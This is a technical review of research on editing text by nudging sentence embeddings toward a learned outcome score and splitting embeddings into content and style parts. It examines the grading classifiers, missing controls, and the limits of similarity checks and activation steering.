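Two outside classifiers scored the decoded texts. The formality classifier, from the s-nlp account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is built on the multilingual language model XLM-R and classifies 85% of English test sentences correctly. The toxicity classifier is Hanu's *Detoxify*, whose models were trained on Jigsaw data, one of the sources of the ParaDetox comments.

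| | Formality test | Toxicity test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean learned score, comments with worse outcomes | Informal: 0.19 (casual), 0.26 (advice) | Toxic: 0.13 (community), 0.11 (moderation-sensitive) |
| Mean learned score, comments with better outcomes | Formal: 0.82 (casual), 0.84 (advice) | Neutral: 0.88 in both |
| Step size λ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Mean grade before nudging | About 0.2 formality | About 0.9 toxicity |
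| Mean grade after ten steps | Nearly 1.0 formality | About 0.1 toxicity |

Both edits worked, according to the graders' ratings. The changes are large and in the direction that the simulated outcome favours. The score separates toxic from neutral comments slightly better than it separates informal from formal ones, perhaps because a single swear word is often enough to identify a toxic comment.

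A formality score near 1.0 doesn't necessarily mean that a comment is formal. In the usage example that s-nlp publishes, the grader gives "Hey, what's up?" a score of 0.88. The low starting average shows that the grader gives low scores to most of the informal comments, but it evidently scores some casual writing highly too.

Part of the rise may also come from SONAR itself. Duquenne and colleagues trained its decoder partly to restore corrupted sentences, so it may turn "u dnt" into standard English even if the embedding isn't moved. Wibisono and Wang don't report a control that decodes the unmoved embeddings.

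They also don't report how much of the original comment survives, which is a serious gap for toxicity. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with EdiText, toxicity fell almost to zero at the point where the original reply had disappeared. An average toxicity of 0.1 could mean that the comments make the same points politely, or that the decoder has replaced them with harmless sentences on other subjects.

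Wibisono and Wang could have made a better comparison by checking the style and meaning of their nudged texts against existing human rewrites. Rao and Tetreault collected four rewrites by selected workers for every informal sentence in their test set, and every toxic comment in ParaDetox has a neutral paraphrase.

### Five comments before and after

Wibisono and Wang publish five pairs of sentences from the no-context formality test. In the table, a change is wanted if a person making the comment more formal would make it, and harmless if it does little for formality but leaves the meaning roughly the same.

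| Nudged | Original | Wanted | Harmless | Meaning-changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If you think that they are, however, you are likely to be right." | "but if you think they are youre prob right" | "but" to "however"; "youre" to "you are"; "prob" to "likely"; capital and punctuation | Added "that" | None |
| "If you do not, you will be sorry for it." | "if u dnt u'll rgret it" | Standard spelling; no contraction; capital and punctuation | "regret" to "be sorry for" | None |
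| "Looking at marriage, you are thinking about this too much." | "eeek marriage your thinking about this too much." | "eeek" removed; "your" to "you are" | Added "Looking at" | None |
| "True, what were you thinking of, as to my God?" | "yes what were you thinking o my god" | Capital and punctuation | "yes" to "True" | "thinking" to "thinking of"; "o my god" to "as to my God" |
| "Humpty, no. Stop asking stupid questions." | "umm no stop asking dumb questions!" | Two separate sentences; no exclamation mark | "dumb" to "stupid" | "umm" to "Humpty" |

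Most of the wanted changes resemble human edits. Rao and Tetreault examined a sample of 50 formal rewrites and found that 47% paraphrased phrases, 46% changed capitalisation, 40% changed punctuation and 12% expanded contractions. All four kinds of change occur in the five nudged sentences. The first sentence is a good formal rewrite. In the third, the nudge also corrected "your" to "you are", which requires some information about the sentence's grammar.

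The edit badly distorted the meaning of the fourth sentence. In the original, "what were you thinking" is a reproach and "o my god" is an exclamation, but the nudged version is a literal question about what someone was thinking of in relation to the writer's God. The last sentence addresses someone called Humpty, who doesn't appear in the original. It is also no kinder, since "stupid" is about as rude as "dumb", but the simulated outcome depended only on formality.

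Three of the nudged texts contain a similar error, in which words that look more like ordinary prose replace an interjection: "eeek" becomes "Looking at", "umm" becomes "Humpty", and "o my god" becomes "as to my God". A person would normally leave the interjection out of a formal version. A likely explanation is that the original embedding still contains a trace of the interjection, and the decoder fills its place with the nearest phrase that suits the new style. "Humpty", for example, shares the letters "um" with "umm". Five sentences are too few to establish this, but searching for interjections in a larger set of nudged comments would be an easy test.

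The nudged sentences are also longer. The five originals have 37 words in total and the nudged versions have 49, an increase of about a third. Expanding contractions and abbreviations accounts for only four of the twelve extra words. In Rao and Tetreault's corpus, human rewriting increased the average length by about 6%, from 11.9 to 12.6 words. The example sentences are few and unusually full of abbreviations, but we would expect this difference if the nudge added wordiness along with formality, as in the two-dimensional example with formality and length.

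The average formality rating probably won't reveal errors like this. "As to my God" is wrong but stiff, so the error shouldn't lower its score from a formality classifier. Wibisono and Wang say the main meaning is generally preserved but don't report how often such errors occur.

For toxicity, the paper includes no nudged sentences, only examples of comments that score high or low, where low means toxic. "how does all this crap add up?" scores low although it attacks nobody, while "This makes religious people look unsuitable." scores high. These examples suggest that the score responds more to coarse language than to hostility. Editing an insult to raise its score may therefore remove the swearing but leave the insult.

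### No real readers

The outcomes in all these tests are simulated, not measured from real readers. Formulas produce the helpfulness and priority scores by giving a fixed number of points for formal or neutral wording. The tests show that the method can find a property that affects the outcome, but not that formal comments get more helpful replies on Yahoo Answers or anywhere else.

Real outcomes would also make the search harder. To attribute an effect to formality alone, Wibisono and Wang assume that formal and informal comments with the same content and context don't differ systematically in other ways, such as length, directness or politeness. If they do, the measured effect combines formality with those other differences. Real readers may well prefer a polite comment to a formal one, and a score trained on their responses would then partly reflect politeness.

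Even a correct estimate of how formal comments affect readers would not apply directly to an edited comment such as "Humpty, no." The causal argument compares mixes of existing texts in which formal ones are more or less common. It excludes arbitrary vectors because they may not correspond to any coherent text. Nudging creates such vectors and relies on the decoder to turn them into sentences, which is why Wibisono and Wang call it a diagnostic step.

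In one experiment, Wibisono and Wang wrote short series of medical treatments as sentences, such as "The first treatment is a", and encoded them with SONAR. The expected outcome was 10 points, plus 5 for each treatment of type a, 10 for each b and 15 for each c, so they could calculate it exactly from the decoded text without a classifier. The average stayed at 36.2 for the first two steps and then rose to 48.2 by the fifth. When they reversed the formula so that treatments lowered the outcome, the average rose from 73.8 to 89.8, again with almost no change in the first two steps. The delay is consistent with a decoder that has to choose between discrete words, since the embedding can move some way before any word changes. The gains show that nudging can improve the true outcome of a decoded text, at least for sentences with a rigid form and an outcome that depends only on how many treatments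 of each type they list.

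## Whether the grading classifiers are a fair check

Anyone can check an edited treatment sentence by counting its treatments. No formula gives a comment's formality or toxicity, so the evidence that nudging improved the comments is a change in a classifier's rating. A classifier not used in the optimisation can still make the same mistakes as the learned score. Its rating can also change because of edits the decoder makes without any nudge, and it doesn't show whether the comment kept its meaning.

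### Where the graders' training data came from

The model card for s-nlp's *xlmr_formality_classifier* lists XFORMAL, a multilingual formality dataset, as the training data. *Olá, Bonjour, Salve! XFORMAL* (Briakou, Lu and colleagues) introduced that dataset as formal rewrites of informal text in Brazilian Portuguese, French and Italian. The dataset has no English, yet the card reports results on 41,600 English test sentences. The English data most likely came from GYAFC, because the page for a related s-nlp model, *mdeberta-base-formality-ranker*, is tagged with both the XFORMAL and GYAFC papers.

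Wibisono and Wang also took their comments from GYAFC. If the inference is right, the grader's training data may contain some of the comments they edited, along with paid workers' formal rewrites of them. At the least, the grader and the learned score both learned what counts as formal from the same group of workers.

The grader is a separate network that takes words as input instead of SONAR vectors, so a nudge that exploits a quirk of the vector space shouldn't raise its rating. The grader is much less likely to expose a quirk of the workers' rewrites. If the workers tended to pad their sentences, both models could score padding as formal. If the learned score and the grader each wrongly reward 10% of edits, and their mistakes are independent, they both wrongly reward the same edit only 1% of the time. If they make the same mistakes, that rises to 10%, and the grader catches none of the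 learned score's errors.

The grader also mistakes informal sentences for formal ones more often than the reverse. It correctly labels 96% of formal English sentences but only 73% of informal ones. On the model card, "I like you. I love you" gets a formality rating of 0.99, so plain wording and standard spelling are apparently enough for a sentence to count as formal.

The nudged comments in the formality test ended with an average rating of nearly 1.0, which is another reason to doubt the grader. Formal comments written by people averaged only about 0.9 at the start of another of Wibisono and Wang's tests, in which the simulated outcome favours informal comments in casual threads. Either the nudged comments really are more formal, or the grader gives higher ratings to something that nudging exaggerates.

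The toxicity grader, Detoxify, comes in three versions. According to Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, each was trained on data from one of the three Jigsaw challenges, which were public competitions to detect toxic comments. The model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta* lists Wikipedia comments as the source for the original version, a collection called Civil Comments for the "unbiased" version, and both for the multilingual one. Wibisono and Wang don't say which version they used. Where they downloaded it could also matter, because Unitary warns that the copies on Hugging Face give different results from the Detoxify library.

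Some ParaDetox comments also come from Jigsaw, so this grader may have been trained on comments that Wibisono and Wang edited. The overlap is less worrying here because a grader that had memorised a toxic comment would correctly rate the original as toxic, and it couldn't have memorised the decoded text, which is new.

A bigger problem is that the grader probably relies on coarse language to detect toxicity, as the learned score seems to. Unitary warns that Detoxify is likely to classify a comment with swear words as toxic whatever its tone, even if the writer is joking. An edit that removed only the swearing from an insult could therefore improve both the learned score and the grader's score.

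### Decoding without a nudge

A nudged comment has also passed through the encoder and the decoder, and these can change its rating by themselves. Let G be the grader's rating, x the original text, a its embedding and D the decoder. The total change in the rating has two parts:

G(D(a_new)) − G(x) = [G(D(a)) − G(x)] + [G(D(a_new)) − G(D(a))]

The first bracket is the effect of encoding and decoding alone, which a decode-only control would measure. Only the second comes from the nudge.

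For badly spelled comments, the first bracket is probably positive. SONAR's vectors probably keep little of the exact spelling, so the decoder has to supply it. If most of the decoder's training text was correctly spelled, it will usually output the standard spelling.

The capital letters and corrected spelling in the five published comments could therefore appear without a nudge, and a lenient grader would probably score the comments higher for them. The size of this effect is unknown without a control that decodes the embeddings unchanged.

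Another experiment by Wibisono and Wang shows how much text can change even when its embedding isn't moved toward a score. They split the embeddings of short food reviews into two parts, rejoined the parts and decoded the result. "This tempeh is forgettable and lifeless" became "This tempeh is unpleasant and unattractive", and a broccoli described as "magnificent and flavorful" became "delicious and delicious". Splitting and rejoining the embedding adds its own errors, so the decoder alone would probably change the text less than these examples suggest.

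Two of their results suggest that the nudge still causes much of the change in formality. First, they describe a steady rise in formality over the ten steps. The decoder needs only one pass to repair a comment's spelling, so repairs alone would cause a jump in the first decoded text and little change afterwards. Second, in the test where informal comments do better in casual threads, nudging lowered the average formality of formal comments from about 0.9 to 0.5. A decoder that favours standard prose would work against this change.

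The fall of 0.4 is smaller than the rise of almost 0.8 in the first formality test, which used the same number and size of steps. A pull towards standard prose would explain the difference, as would the grader's tendency to label informal sentences as formal. A decode-only run would help distinguish between these explanations.

Another useful control would be to move the embedding the same distance in a random direction. A decoder might produce stiff, bookish sentences whenever an embedding is far from its training distribution, whatever the direction of the move. If random moves also raised formality, less of the effect could be attributed to the learned score. The grading classifier may also have a default prediction for garbled text, as in the control-code experiments described later.

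### When the grader makes more errors for one group

An average rating can also hide errors that affect some writers more than others. Unitary says Detoxify's response to swear words could bias it against vulnerable minority groups. The training data for the "unbiased" version includes labels for nine identities mentioned in comments, such as Muslim, black and female. These labels don't record the writer's dialect, so they don't directly address errors on dialects in which swearing is friendly or routine.

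For the formality grader, s-nlp reports error rates by language. It recognises 73% of informal sentences in English but only 60% in Portuguese. For formal sentences, the figures are 96% and 91%. Let t be the share of formal texts that the grader labels as formal, and u the share of informal texts that it wrongly labels as formal. If both shares stay the same after an edit, then

measured change = (t − u) × true change

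For English, t − u is 0.963 − 0.274 = 0.689, and for Portuguese it is 0.908 − 0.400 = 0.508. Suppose an edit changes 50 of every 100 texts from informal to formal. The number graded as formal would rise by 34 in English and 25 in Portuguese, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the edit works less well in Portuguese.

Constant error rates like these shrink a change but can't reverse its direction as long as t is larger than u. Error rates can create or hide a reversal only if they change with the edit. In the following invented example, a toxicity grader flags every comment that contains a swear word and no others. Members of group A swear only when they are hostile, while members of group B also swear among friends. Each group has 100 comments.

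| Edit | Group | Hostile comments | Flagged comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace swearing with polite wording | A | 60 → 20 | 60 → 20 |
| Replace swearing with polite wording | B | 20 → 40 | 50 → 10 |
| Make the tone friendlier, in the group's own style | A | 60 → 30 | 60 → 30 |
| Make the tone friendlier, in the group's own style | B | 20 → 10 | 50 → 80 |

The polite wording helps group A but harms group B, where jokes between friends now read as cold put-downs. The grader misses this harm because the number of flagged comments falls by 40 in both groups. The friendlier tone, by contrast, reduces hostility in both groups but leads to more friendly swearing in group B, so the flags wrongly indicate that it harms that group.

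This problem shouldn't arise in Wibisono and Wang's tests, because they assigned the comments to threads themselves. Formal comments in casual threads come from the same pool as formal comments in advice threads, so the grader should make the same errors on both. In real forums, each type of thread has its own regular writers, so a researcher would need to measure the grader's errors separately for each group, before and after the edit.

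### Similarity scores and reversed meanings

Neither classifier measures whether a comment kept its meaning. A common automatic check for this embeds the original and edited texts and accepts the edit if their cosine similarity is above a cutoff. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested such checks and found that their results depend mostly on how much of the wording changed.

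Reversing a sentence's meaning often takes only one changed word, while restating it replaces most of the words. "If you do not, you will be sorry for it" keeps the meaning of "if u dnt u'll rgret it", but the two sentences share only two of their 13 different words, an overlap of 0.15. Changing "dnt" to "do" in the original reverses its meaning, but the two versions share five of their seven different words, an overlap of 0.71. In Frias's collection of short instructions, full restatements had an average overlap of about 0.06 with the original, and reversals about 0.72.

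Frias embedded 20 instructions, with a reversal and a restatement of each, using nine encoder configurations. In all 180 comparisons, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. The comparison mixed up meaning with wording, so it doesn't show that the encoders can't represent a reversal. Frias briefly held a similar claim and dropped it for this reason.

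To separate the two, Frias built a set of 80 pairs in which faithful and reversed versions overlapped equally with the original. In 29 of 36 comparisons, the reversal now moved the embedding more than the faithful version did. For pairs that shared most of their words, the two best encoders gave the faithful version the higher similarity between 79% and 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So some embeddings reflect a reversal, but a large change in wording can obscure it.

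Frias audited a check in a working system that is meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer means the same as the original. The alarm goes off if the cosine similarity between the two falls below 0.60. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning because none had a similarity below 0.83. For example, an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness had a similarity of 0.96 with an instruction to administer it. The check did worst on changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "must" turned into "should". A formality edit could easily weaken an obligation in this way, since formal writing is often more cautious.

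For nudged comments, a single cutoff is likely to reject some good edits and accept some bad ones. A good formal rewrite changes many words and may score below the cutoff, while a small slip that reverses the meaning stays above it. Frias found that the best cutoffs for high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56. A nudged comment's overlap with the original can fall from high to low over ten steps, so a cutoff that suits the first few steps may be wrong for the last.

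Comparing the original embedding with the moved one before decoding would measure only how far the embedding moved. It would miss everything the decoder does, so it would not check the text's meaning. Word overlap isn't a good substitute because it is highest for unchanged text, as in the biography experiments described later.

Frias also tried a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a faithful pair above an altered one, was 0.83 on the first set of instructions but 0.53 on a set written separately. Frias's own test sets are small, one person labelled them, and the text came from one language model, so the exact figures may not carry over to comments or to SONAR. Still, the drug example is reason enough not to treat a high cosine similarity as proof that an edit preserved the text's meaning. For a small set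 of nudged comments, having people read each pair would be safer.

### Grading treatment sequences by formula

The treatment experiments avoid most of these problems because Wibisono and Wang could calculate the outcome from the decoded text. They wrote the treatments both as the sentences described earlier and as sequences of one to six letters, such as "a b c". The "rising" formula, given earlier, starts at 10 points and adds 5 for each a, 10 for each b and 15 for each c. The "falling" formula starts at 100 and subtracts the same points for each treatment.

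One pair of runs used a separately trained score for each formula. Another pair used a single score trained with a context X, where X = 0 meant that the rising formula applied and X = 1 meant that the falling one did. Every run had five nudging steps.

| Text | Formula | Start | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Rising | 45.5 | 47.2 | 54.7 | 64.7 |
| Letters | Falling | 64.5 | 65.9 | 68.9 | 74.5 |
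| Letters, with context | Rising (X = 0) | 45.5 | 47.7 | 64.2 | 77.5 |
| Letters, with context | Falling (X = 1) | 64.5 | 64.2 | 62.2 | 68.1 |
| Sentences | Rising | 36.2 | 36.2 | 37.8 | 48.2 |
| Sentences | Falling | 73.8 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 89.8 |

The average outcome rose in all six runs. The last value is close to the maximum of 95, which a single treatment of type a would give. This may be why the average stopped rising after the fourth step.

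The opposite formulas also serve as a control. If the decoder tended to add treatments regardless of the nudge, it would raise the outcome under the rising formula and lower it under the falling one. Both outcomes rose, so the nudge must have changed the sequences in the intended direction. The small changes after the first step also suggest that decoding alone has little effect here. We can't conclude the same about the comments, because the letter sequences have no spelling or punctuation for the decoder to repair.

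The fourth run shows drift, and its grader is not in doubt. Wibisono and Wang chose every step to raise the learned score, but the true outcome fell from 64.5 to 62.2 over the first three steps before ending at 68.1. Under the falling formula, a lower outcome means more treatments or treatments with more points. So for X = 1, the nudge at first changed the sequences in the wrong direction, the same direction as for X = 0.

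A rough calculation separates the shared change from the intended one. After three steps, the treatments in the decoded sequences were worth 18.7 more points for X = 0 and 2.3 more for X = 1. If the intended effect is equally strong in both contexts, it adds 8.2 points for X = 0 and subtracts 8.2 for X = 1, while a shared shift adds 10.5 to both. The same calculation for the runs with separate scores gives a shared shift of 2.4 points. All of these runs used the same decoder, so most of the larger shift probably comes from using a single score for both contexts.

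The main weakness of these experiments is the filter. Wibisono and Wang drew the decoded letters at random from the decoder's likely outputs and say that they removed sequences with more than three letters or any letter other than a, b or c. They can't have applied this rule as written. Three treatments of type c are worth 45 points, so the highest possible outcome for the remaining sequences is 55 under the rising formula, but the reported averages reach 64.7 and 77.5.

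Even without any nudge, the rule would also have raised the results under the falling formula. The starting averages fit sequences in which every length from one to six is equally common. Removing those with four or more letters would leave an average of two letters and immediately raise the result from 64.5 to about 80, but the reported value after the first step is 65.9. A limit of six letters, the length of the longest original sequences, would fit the reported numbers better.

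Wibisono and Wang don't report how many sequences the filter removed, and removing sequences can change an average even if no sequence improves. Suppose half of the sequences have an outcome of 30 and the other half 60, for an average of 45. If the nudge improves none of them but garbles 60% of the low-scoring half, and the filter removes the garbled ones, the average of the rest rises to 51.4. Under the falling formula, removing the same sequences would lower the average from 65 to 58.6, so it can't explain a rise in both averages. But the two nudges point in different directions and may garble different sequences. If each tends to garble the sequences with the worst outcomes under its own formula, the filter would make both results look better than they are.

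## Restricting the edit to style

Wibisono and Wang moved the whole SONAR embedding of each comment, so an edit for formality could also change what the comment said. To prevent this, they propose splitting the embedding into a content part and a style part, moving only the style part, and rejoining the two before decoding.

The editor decides what counts as content. A headline about a tennis tournament must stay about that tournament, but its wording can become more formal or less blunt. Sentiment could count as either style or content. Researchers who build style embeddings usually treat it as style, yet turning praise for a restaurant into a complaint changes what readers learn from the review. Wibisono and Wang specify only the content and count everything else as style, because they want to use the learned score to find the influential feature rather than choose it in advance.

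### Style embeddings that reveal the subject

Several research groups have published style embeddings, which an editor could try moving. Wibisono and Wang tested two of them, a 2022 embedding by Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, and StyleDistance, published by Patel and colleagues in 2025. They wrote short reviews such as "This tempeh is forgettable and lifeless." Each review described a food or a drink with equal probability and, independently, used positive or negative adjectives with equal probability.

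They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from an embedding, to tell whether the item was a food or a drink. If a style embedding contained no information about content, the probe would be right about half the time. Its accuracy was 0.97 with StyleDistance and 0.96 with the older embedding. Moving such an embedding might leave this information unchanged, but nothing prevents the move from changing the subject.

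The choice of training texts probably explains much of the leak. *Style or Content?* (2026) describes style classifiers trained on texts whose styles shared none, some or all of their content. It tests whether a text's counterpart in another style can be found using only the classifier's learned representation. The search succeeded more than 70% of the time when the styles shared no content in training, and less than 10% when they shared all of it. Even then, the classifiers recognised style well. A classifier can use subject to identify style if formal texts are mostly about law and informal ones about dating, but not if every subject occurs in every style.

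### Four training losses

Wibisono and Wang therefore train their split on pairs of texts. Let h(c, s) be the embedding of a text with content c and style s. One network, γ_C, computes a content vector from an embedding, a second, γ_S, computes a style vector, and a third, G, rebuilds the embedding from the two. Three of the losses are average squared distances:

L_recon = average of ‖G(γ_C(a), γ_S(a)) − a‖²

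L_cont = average of ‖γ_C(h(c, s)) − γ_C(h(c, s′))‖²

L_style = average of ‖γ_S(h(c, s)) − γ_S(h(c′, s))‖²

The reconstruction loss is low if G can recover the original embedding. The content loss is low if two texts with the same content but different styles have similar content vectors, and the style loss is low if two texts with the same style but different content have similar style vectors.

The independent-support loss is low when any style can go with any content. To compute it, Wibisono and Wang rescale each coordinate to run from 0 to 1, combine the style vector of one text with the content vector of another, and measure the distance from the combination to the nearest real text. The loss is the largest of these distances. If every positive review were about food and every negative one about drinks, a positive drink review would be far from any real example, and separating sentiment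 from topic would be difficult or impossible.

Each of the first three losses prevents a different failure:

- Without the reconstruction loss, the networks could map every text to the same two vectors. The content and style losses would both be zero, but the vectors would contain no information.
- Without the style loss, the style vector could contain a copy of the whole embedding, and nudging it could change the content.
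- Without the content loss, the content vector could contain the whole embedding. G could then ignore the style vector, and nudging it might change nothing.

Wibisono and Wang's text describes the last two leaks the other way round, but their definitions of the losses imply the version given here.

### What zero loss would guarantee

Wibisono and Wang prove that if the first three losses are exactly zero, the split is perfect, apart from cases with a total probability of zero. Zero content loss means that changing the style never changes the content vector, so it depends only on content. By the same argument, the style vector depends only on style. Two different contents can't have the same content vector, because G would then receive identical inputs for two different embeddings and couldn't rebuild both. Any other perfect split contains the same information, encoded differently.

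The proof assumes that content and style are statistically independent and that together they determine the embedding. Independence means that nearly every combination of content and style is covered, so G can take the content vector of one text and the style vector of another and return the embedding of the first text's content in the second text's style, which is what an editor needs. In real collections, however, writing on some subjects is more formal or more negative than on others, which violates the independence assumption even if every combination sometimes occurs.

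The guarantee also doesn't hold when the losses are merely small. Suppose a leaky system divides its content vectors by 1,000 and G multiplies them by 1,000. The content loss falls by a factor of a million, but the content vector still contains all the style information. In Wibisono and Wang's training run, the content and style losses were low at the start, before the networks had separated content from style, because the networks gave every text nearly the same vectors. Low losses are therefore weak evidence of a good split, and a probe is a better test.

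The proposition covers only style vectors that come from texts. Even an edit restricted to style can leave the training distribution by producing a style vector that belongs to no text, and the proof doesn't cover what G will do with such a vector.

### When other properties change with the edited one

A perfect split between content and style would protect the content, but it wouldn't isolate a single feature of style. Formality, length, directness and politeness would all be in the style part, and an edit to that part could change all of them.

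The causal estimate behind the score has the same problem. It isolates the effect of formality only if formal and informal texts with the same content are otherwise alike on average. If they aren't, it measures the effect of a "bundled" intervention, in which formality changes together with whatever usually accompanies it.

Suppose that, among course descriptions with the same content, 80% of the formal ones are long but only 20% of the informal ones are. Suppose also that formality attracts 4 extra students and length puts off 10. On average, formal descriptions gain 4 students from formality and lose 8 because of length, for a net loss of 4. Informal descriptions lose an average of 2. Formal descriptions therefore do worse by 2 students, although formality by itself helps. That difference correctly estimates what happens if an instructor adopts the formal style as people usually write it,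 but it is wrong for an instructor who can write formally and briefly.

Even if formal and informal descriptions have the same distribution of lengths, an individual rewrite may be much longer than the original. Wibisono and Wang note that their method doesn't produce matched rewrites, in which each text keeps its other properties.

They also outline a stricter approach that defines a separate remainder for each feature. In its simplest form, the feature is a direction in the embedding space, and the remainder is everything perpendicular to it. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a step along the score's direction adds 1.0 to formality and 0.5 to length. The remainder, length − 0.5 × formality, stays fixed as required, but the text still gets longer. To keep length fixed, someone would have to identify it in the embedding and include it in the part to preserve.

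### Three tests on text

Wibisono and Wang tested the split on short reviews with a fixed pattern, on news headlines and on restaurant reviews. The definition of content and the kind of check differed between tests.

| | Food and drink reviews | News headlines | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The item | The facts reported | Restaurant, dish, taste and sentiment |
| Style used in training | The adjectives | Grammatical skeleton | Grammatical skeleton |
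| Check | Probes and sample reconstructions | Sample rewrites | Sample rewrites and a sentiment classifier |
| Result | Good separation | Poor separation | Works on average, with many errors |

In the food and drink reviews, each part predicted its own property perfectly and the other at about the level of chance:

| Embedding | Accuracy for food or drink | Accuracy for positive or negative |
|---|---|---|
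| StyleDistance | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| New content part | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| New style part | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The new split clearly succeeded, but the problem was easy. All of the reviews have the same sentence pattern, and Wibisono and Wang trained the split on that pattern, whereas the two older embeddings are general-purpose. The probes also tested only two broad properties. They can't show whether the style part distinguishes tempeh from broccoli, since both are foods.

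The reconstructed sentences show changes that such probes miss. In the tempeh review, "forgettable and lifeless" became "unpleasant and unattractive", and in another, a "fabulous and glorious" pumpkin became "amazing and wonderful". Both reviews kept the same item and overall opinion, but the tempeh review now makes a different complaint. One possible cause is the choice of training pairs, which Wibisono and Wang don't describe for this test. If two reviews counted as having the same style whenever both were negative, the style loss would have pushed all negative adjectives towards one vector.

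For the headline test, Wibisono and Wang collected 20,000 English headlines of 50 to 80 characters and had a language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, write two new versions of each. The first paraphrased the headline in a different style. For the second, the prompt asked the model to keep the grammatical structure, switch to a university theme and avoid the original nouns, verbs and adjectives, though the model sometimes reused a few. For example, "Queen Camilla is a mom of 2: What to know about her children" became "Professor Thompson is a mentor of 10: What to know about her students".

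Reconstruction worked well, but combining the content of one headline with the style of another did not. Wibisono and Wang gave "West Australians boast about their abundance of lettuce" the style of a headline about Vietnam lifting restrictions on flights and got "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians". Using the style of a headline that began "How to invest in sustainable food" produced "How to farm in Australian wildlife: Sexy New Zealand." This second rewrite has the "How to" and colon of the style headline but loses the story about lettuce. Reconstruction can't reveal this failure because it rejoins two vectors from the same text, which would work even if each contained a full copy of the embedding.

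Wibisono and Wang blame the narrow definition of style. Headlines with the same skeleton usually have a similar style, but so can headlines with different skeletons. The training pairs also discourage both the style vector and the content vector from recording properties such as bluntness. One pair matches a headline in which Whoopi Goldberg "tells" fans to "get a job" with the same-style partner "Academic critics advise entitled student protesters to 'secure a scholarship'". The partner is more genteel, so the style loss penalises recording bluntness in the style vector. The content loss penalises recording it in the content vector, because the paraphrases are supposed to change the style completely. Only the reconstruction loss favours keeping it, so the three losses can't all reach zero.

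The language model also made mistakes about content. The original headline was about racist fans of fantasy, but the paraphrase has Goldberg addressing "Fans of Racist Fantasy". A split trained on such pairs learns to treat a change of meaning as a change of style.

The restaurant test used the same definition of style on much simpler text. Llama wrote one-sentence reviews of Asian restaurants, each naming a restaurant and a dish and describing the taste. Each review's same-style partner kept its sentence structure but changed the restaurant, dish and sentiment, so sentiment counted as content here.

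Wibisono and Wang rewrote "Panda's Palace has an awful Pad Thai that tastes terrible" in the styles of nine other reviews. Six results are still negative, though some are barely grammatical. Two became praise, including "Panda's Palace had incredible Pad Thai which is ridiculously flavorful", and one describes an exquisite Pad Thai that the restaurant serves "terribly". The phrase "ridiculously flavorful" comes from the review that supplied the style. The style vector therefore contained some of that review's content, although the training pairs were designed to remove it.

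In a larger check, Wibisono and Wang rewrote ten reviews in 100 styles each and rated the rewrites with a sentiment classifier on a scale from −2 to +2.

| Original description | Average sentiment after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Amazing, "ridiculously flavorful" Kung Pao chicken | +0.94 |
| "Exquisite" Kung Pao Chicken | +0.75 |
| "Super tender" potstickers that taste amazing | +0.65 |
| "Extremely over salted" General Tso's Chicken | +0.53 |
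| "Ridiculously flavorful and addictive" Pad Thai | +0.45 |
| "Gross" Won Ton soup | −0.07 |
| "Terrible", very salty beef | −0.26 |
| Beef rendang like "stale cardboard" | −0.37 |
| "Awful" Pad Thai that tastes terrible | −0.43 |
| Vegetable Lo Mein with an "unpleasant, bitter taste" | −0.62 |

Nine of the ten averages have the right sign, although the soup is close to neutral. The exception is the over-salted chicken, which has a higher average than the addictive Pad Thai. Wibisono and Wang don't report ratings for the original sentences, so the error may come partly from the classifier. "Over salted" contains no plainly negative word, and the classifier might have misjudged the original too.

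An average also doesn't show how often an opinion was reversed. If every rewrite of the beef review scored either +1 or −1, an average of −0.26 would mean that 37 of the 100 had become positive. An editor who needs to preserve a review's opinion would need the number of reversals, which Wibisono and Wang don't give.

None of these tests nudged a style part. In the headline and restaurant tests, the style vector came from another real text, and decoding such a vector is easier than decoding one that the gradient has moved. Wibisono and Wang nudged the style part alone only in images. For handwritten digits, the content part was a label from 0 to 9, and the style part was four numbers. Nudging them rotated the digits without changing which digits they were. No comparable label exists for everything a comment says, so the result doesn't show whether the method would work on comments.

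### Text variants for experiments on readers

Unintended changes also matter to researchers who want to measure how one feature of a text affects readers. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) generate variants for such experiments by changing a language model's internal activations, the vectors it computes for each token, while it writes.

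They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands. Researchers can often interpret a feature, for example as insults or Marxism. To find candidates, Feldman and colleagues look for features that help to predict a label, such as whether a speaker at a city council meeting was civil, and then choose relevant ones by hand. A language model writes a reply to a text while they add the chosen feature's direction w to each activation vector a:

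a′ = a + α‖a‖w

The factor α sets the strength of the change, and multiplying by the length of *a* keeps the change in proportion to *a*. Like nudging, this moves a vector in a chosen direction, but the direction is fixed instead of following a gradient, and the model can adapt each new word to the ones it has already written.

Feldman and colleagues then measure a feature's intensity in the finished text by how closely the model's activations align with w. A second language model rates the text's coherence from 0 to 3. They prefer features whose intensity rises steadily with α while the text stays coherent. This combination was most common in the middle layers of the models they tried. An outside classifier would be a more independent check, because the intensity measure uses the same direction that produced the text.

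In one of their examples, steering changed a reply's position as well as its tone. A resident had asked a city council to ban leaf blowers, and the model replied as a council member. Without steering, the reply supported a city-wide ban. With the insults feature at α = 0.2, it politely opposed the ban because of its effect on businesses and homeowners. At α = 0.5, it mocked the resident's "failed attempts at relevance". If readers disliked the last reply more than the first, the reason might be the insults or the rejection of the resident's request.

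A set of harmlessly reworded variants would be a useful comparison. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends this for tests that change one fact in a language model's prompt, such as a patient's gender. The changed fact should affect the output more than a harmless rewording does. In the leaf-blower example, several unsteered replies would show how often the model changes sides by chance.

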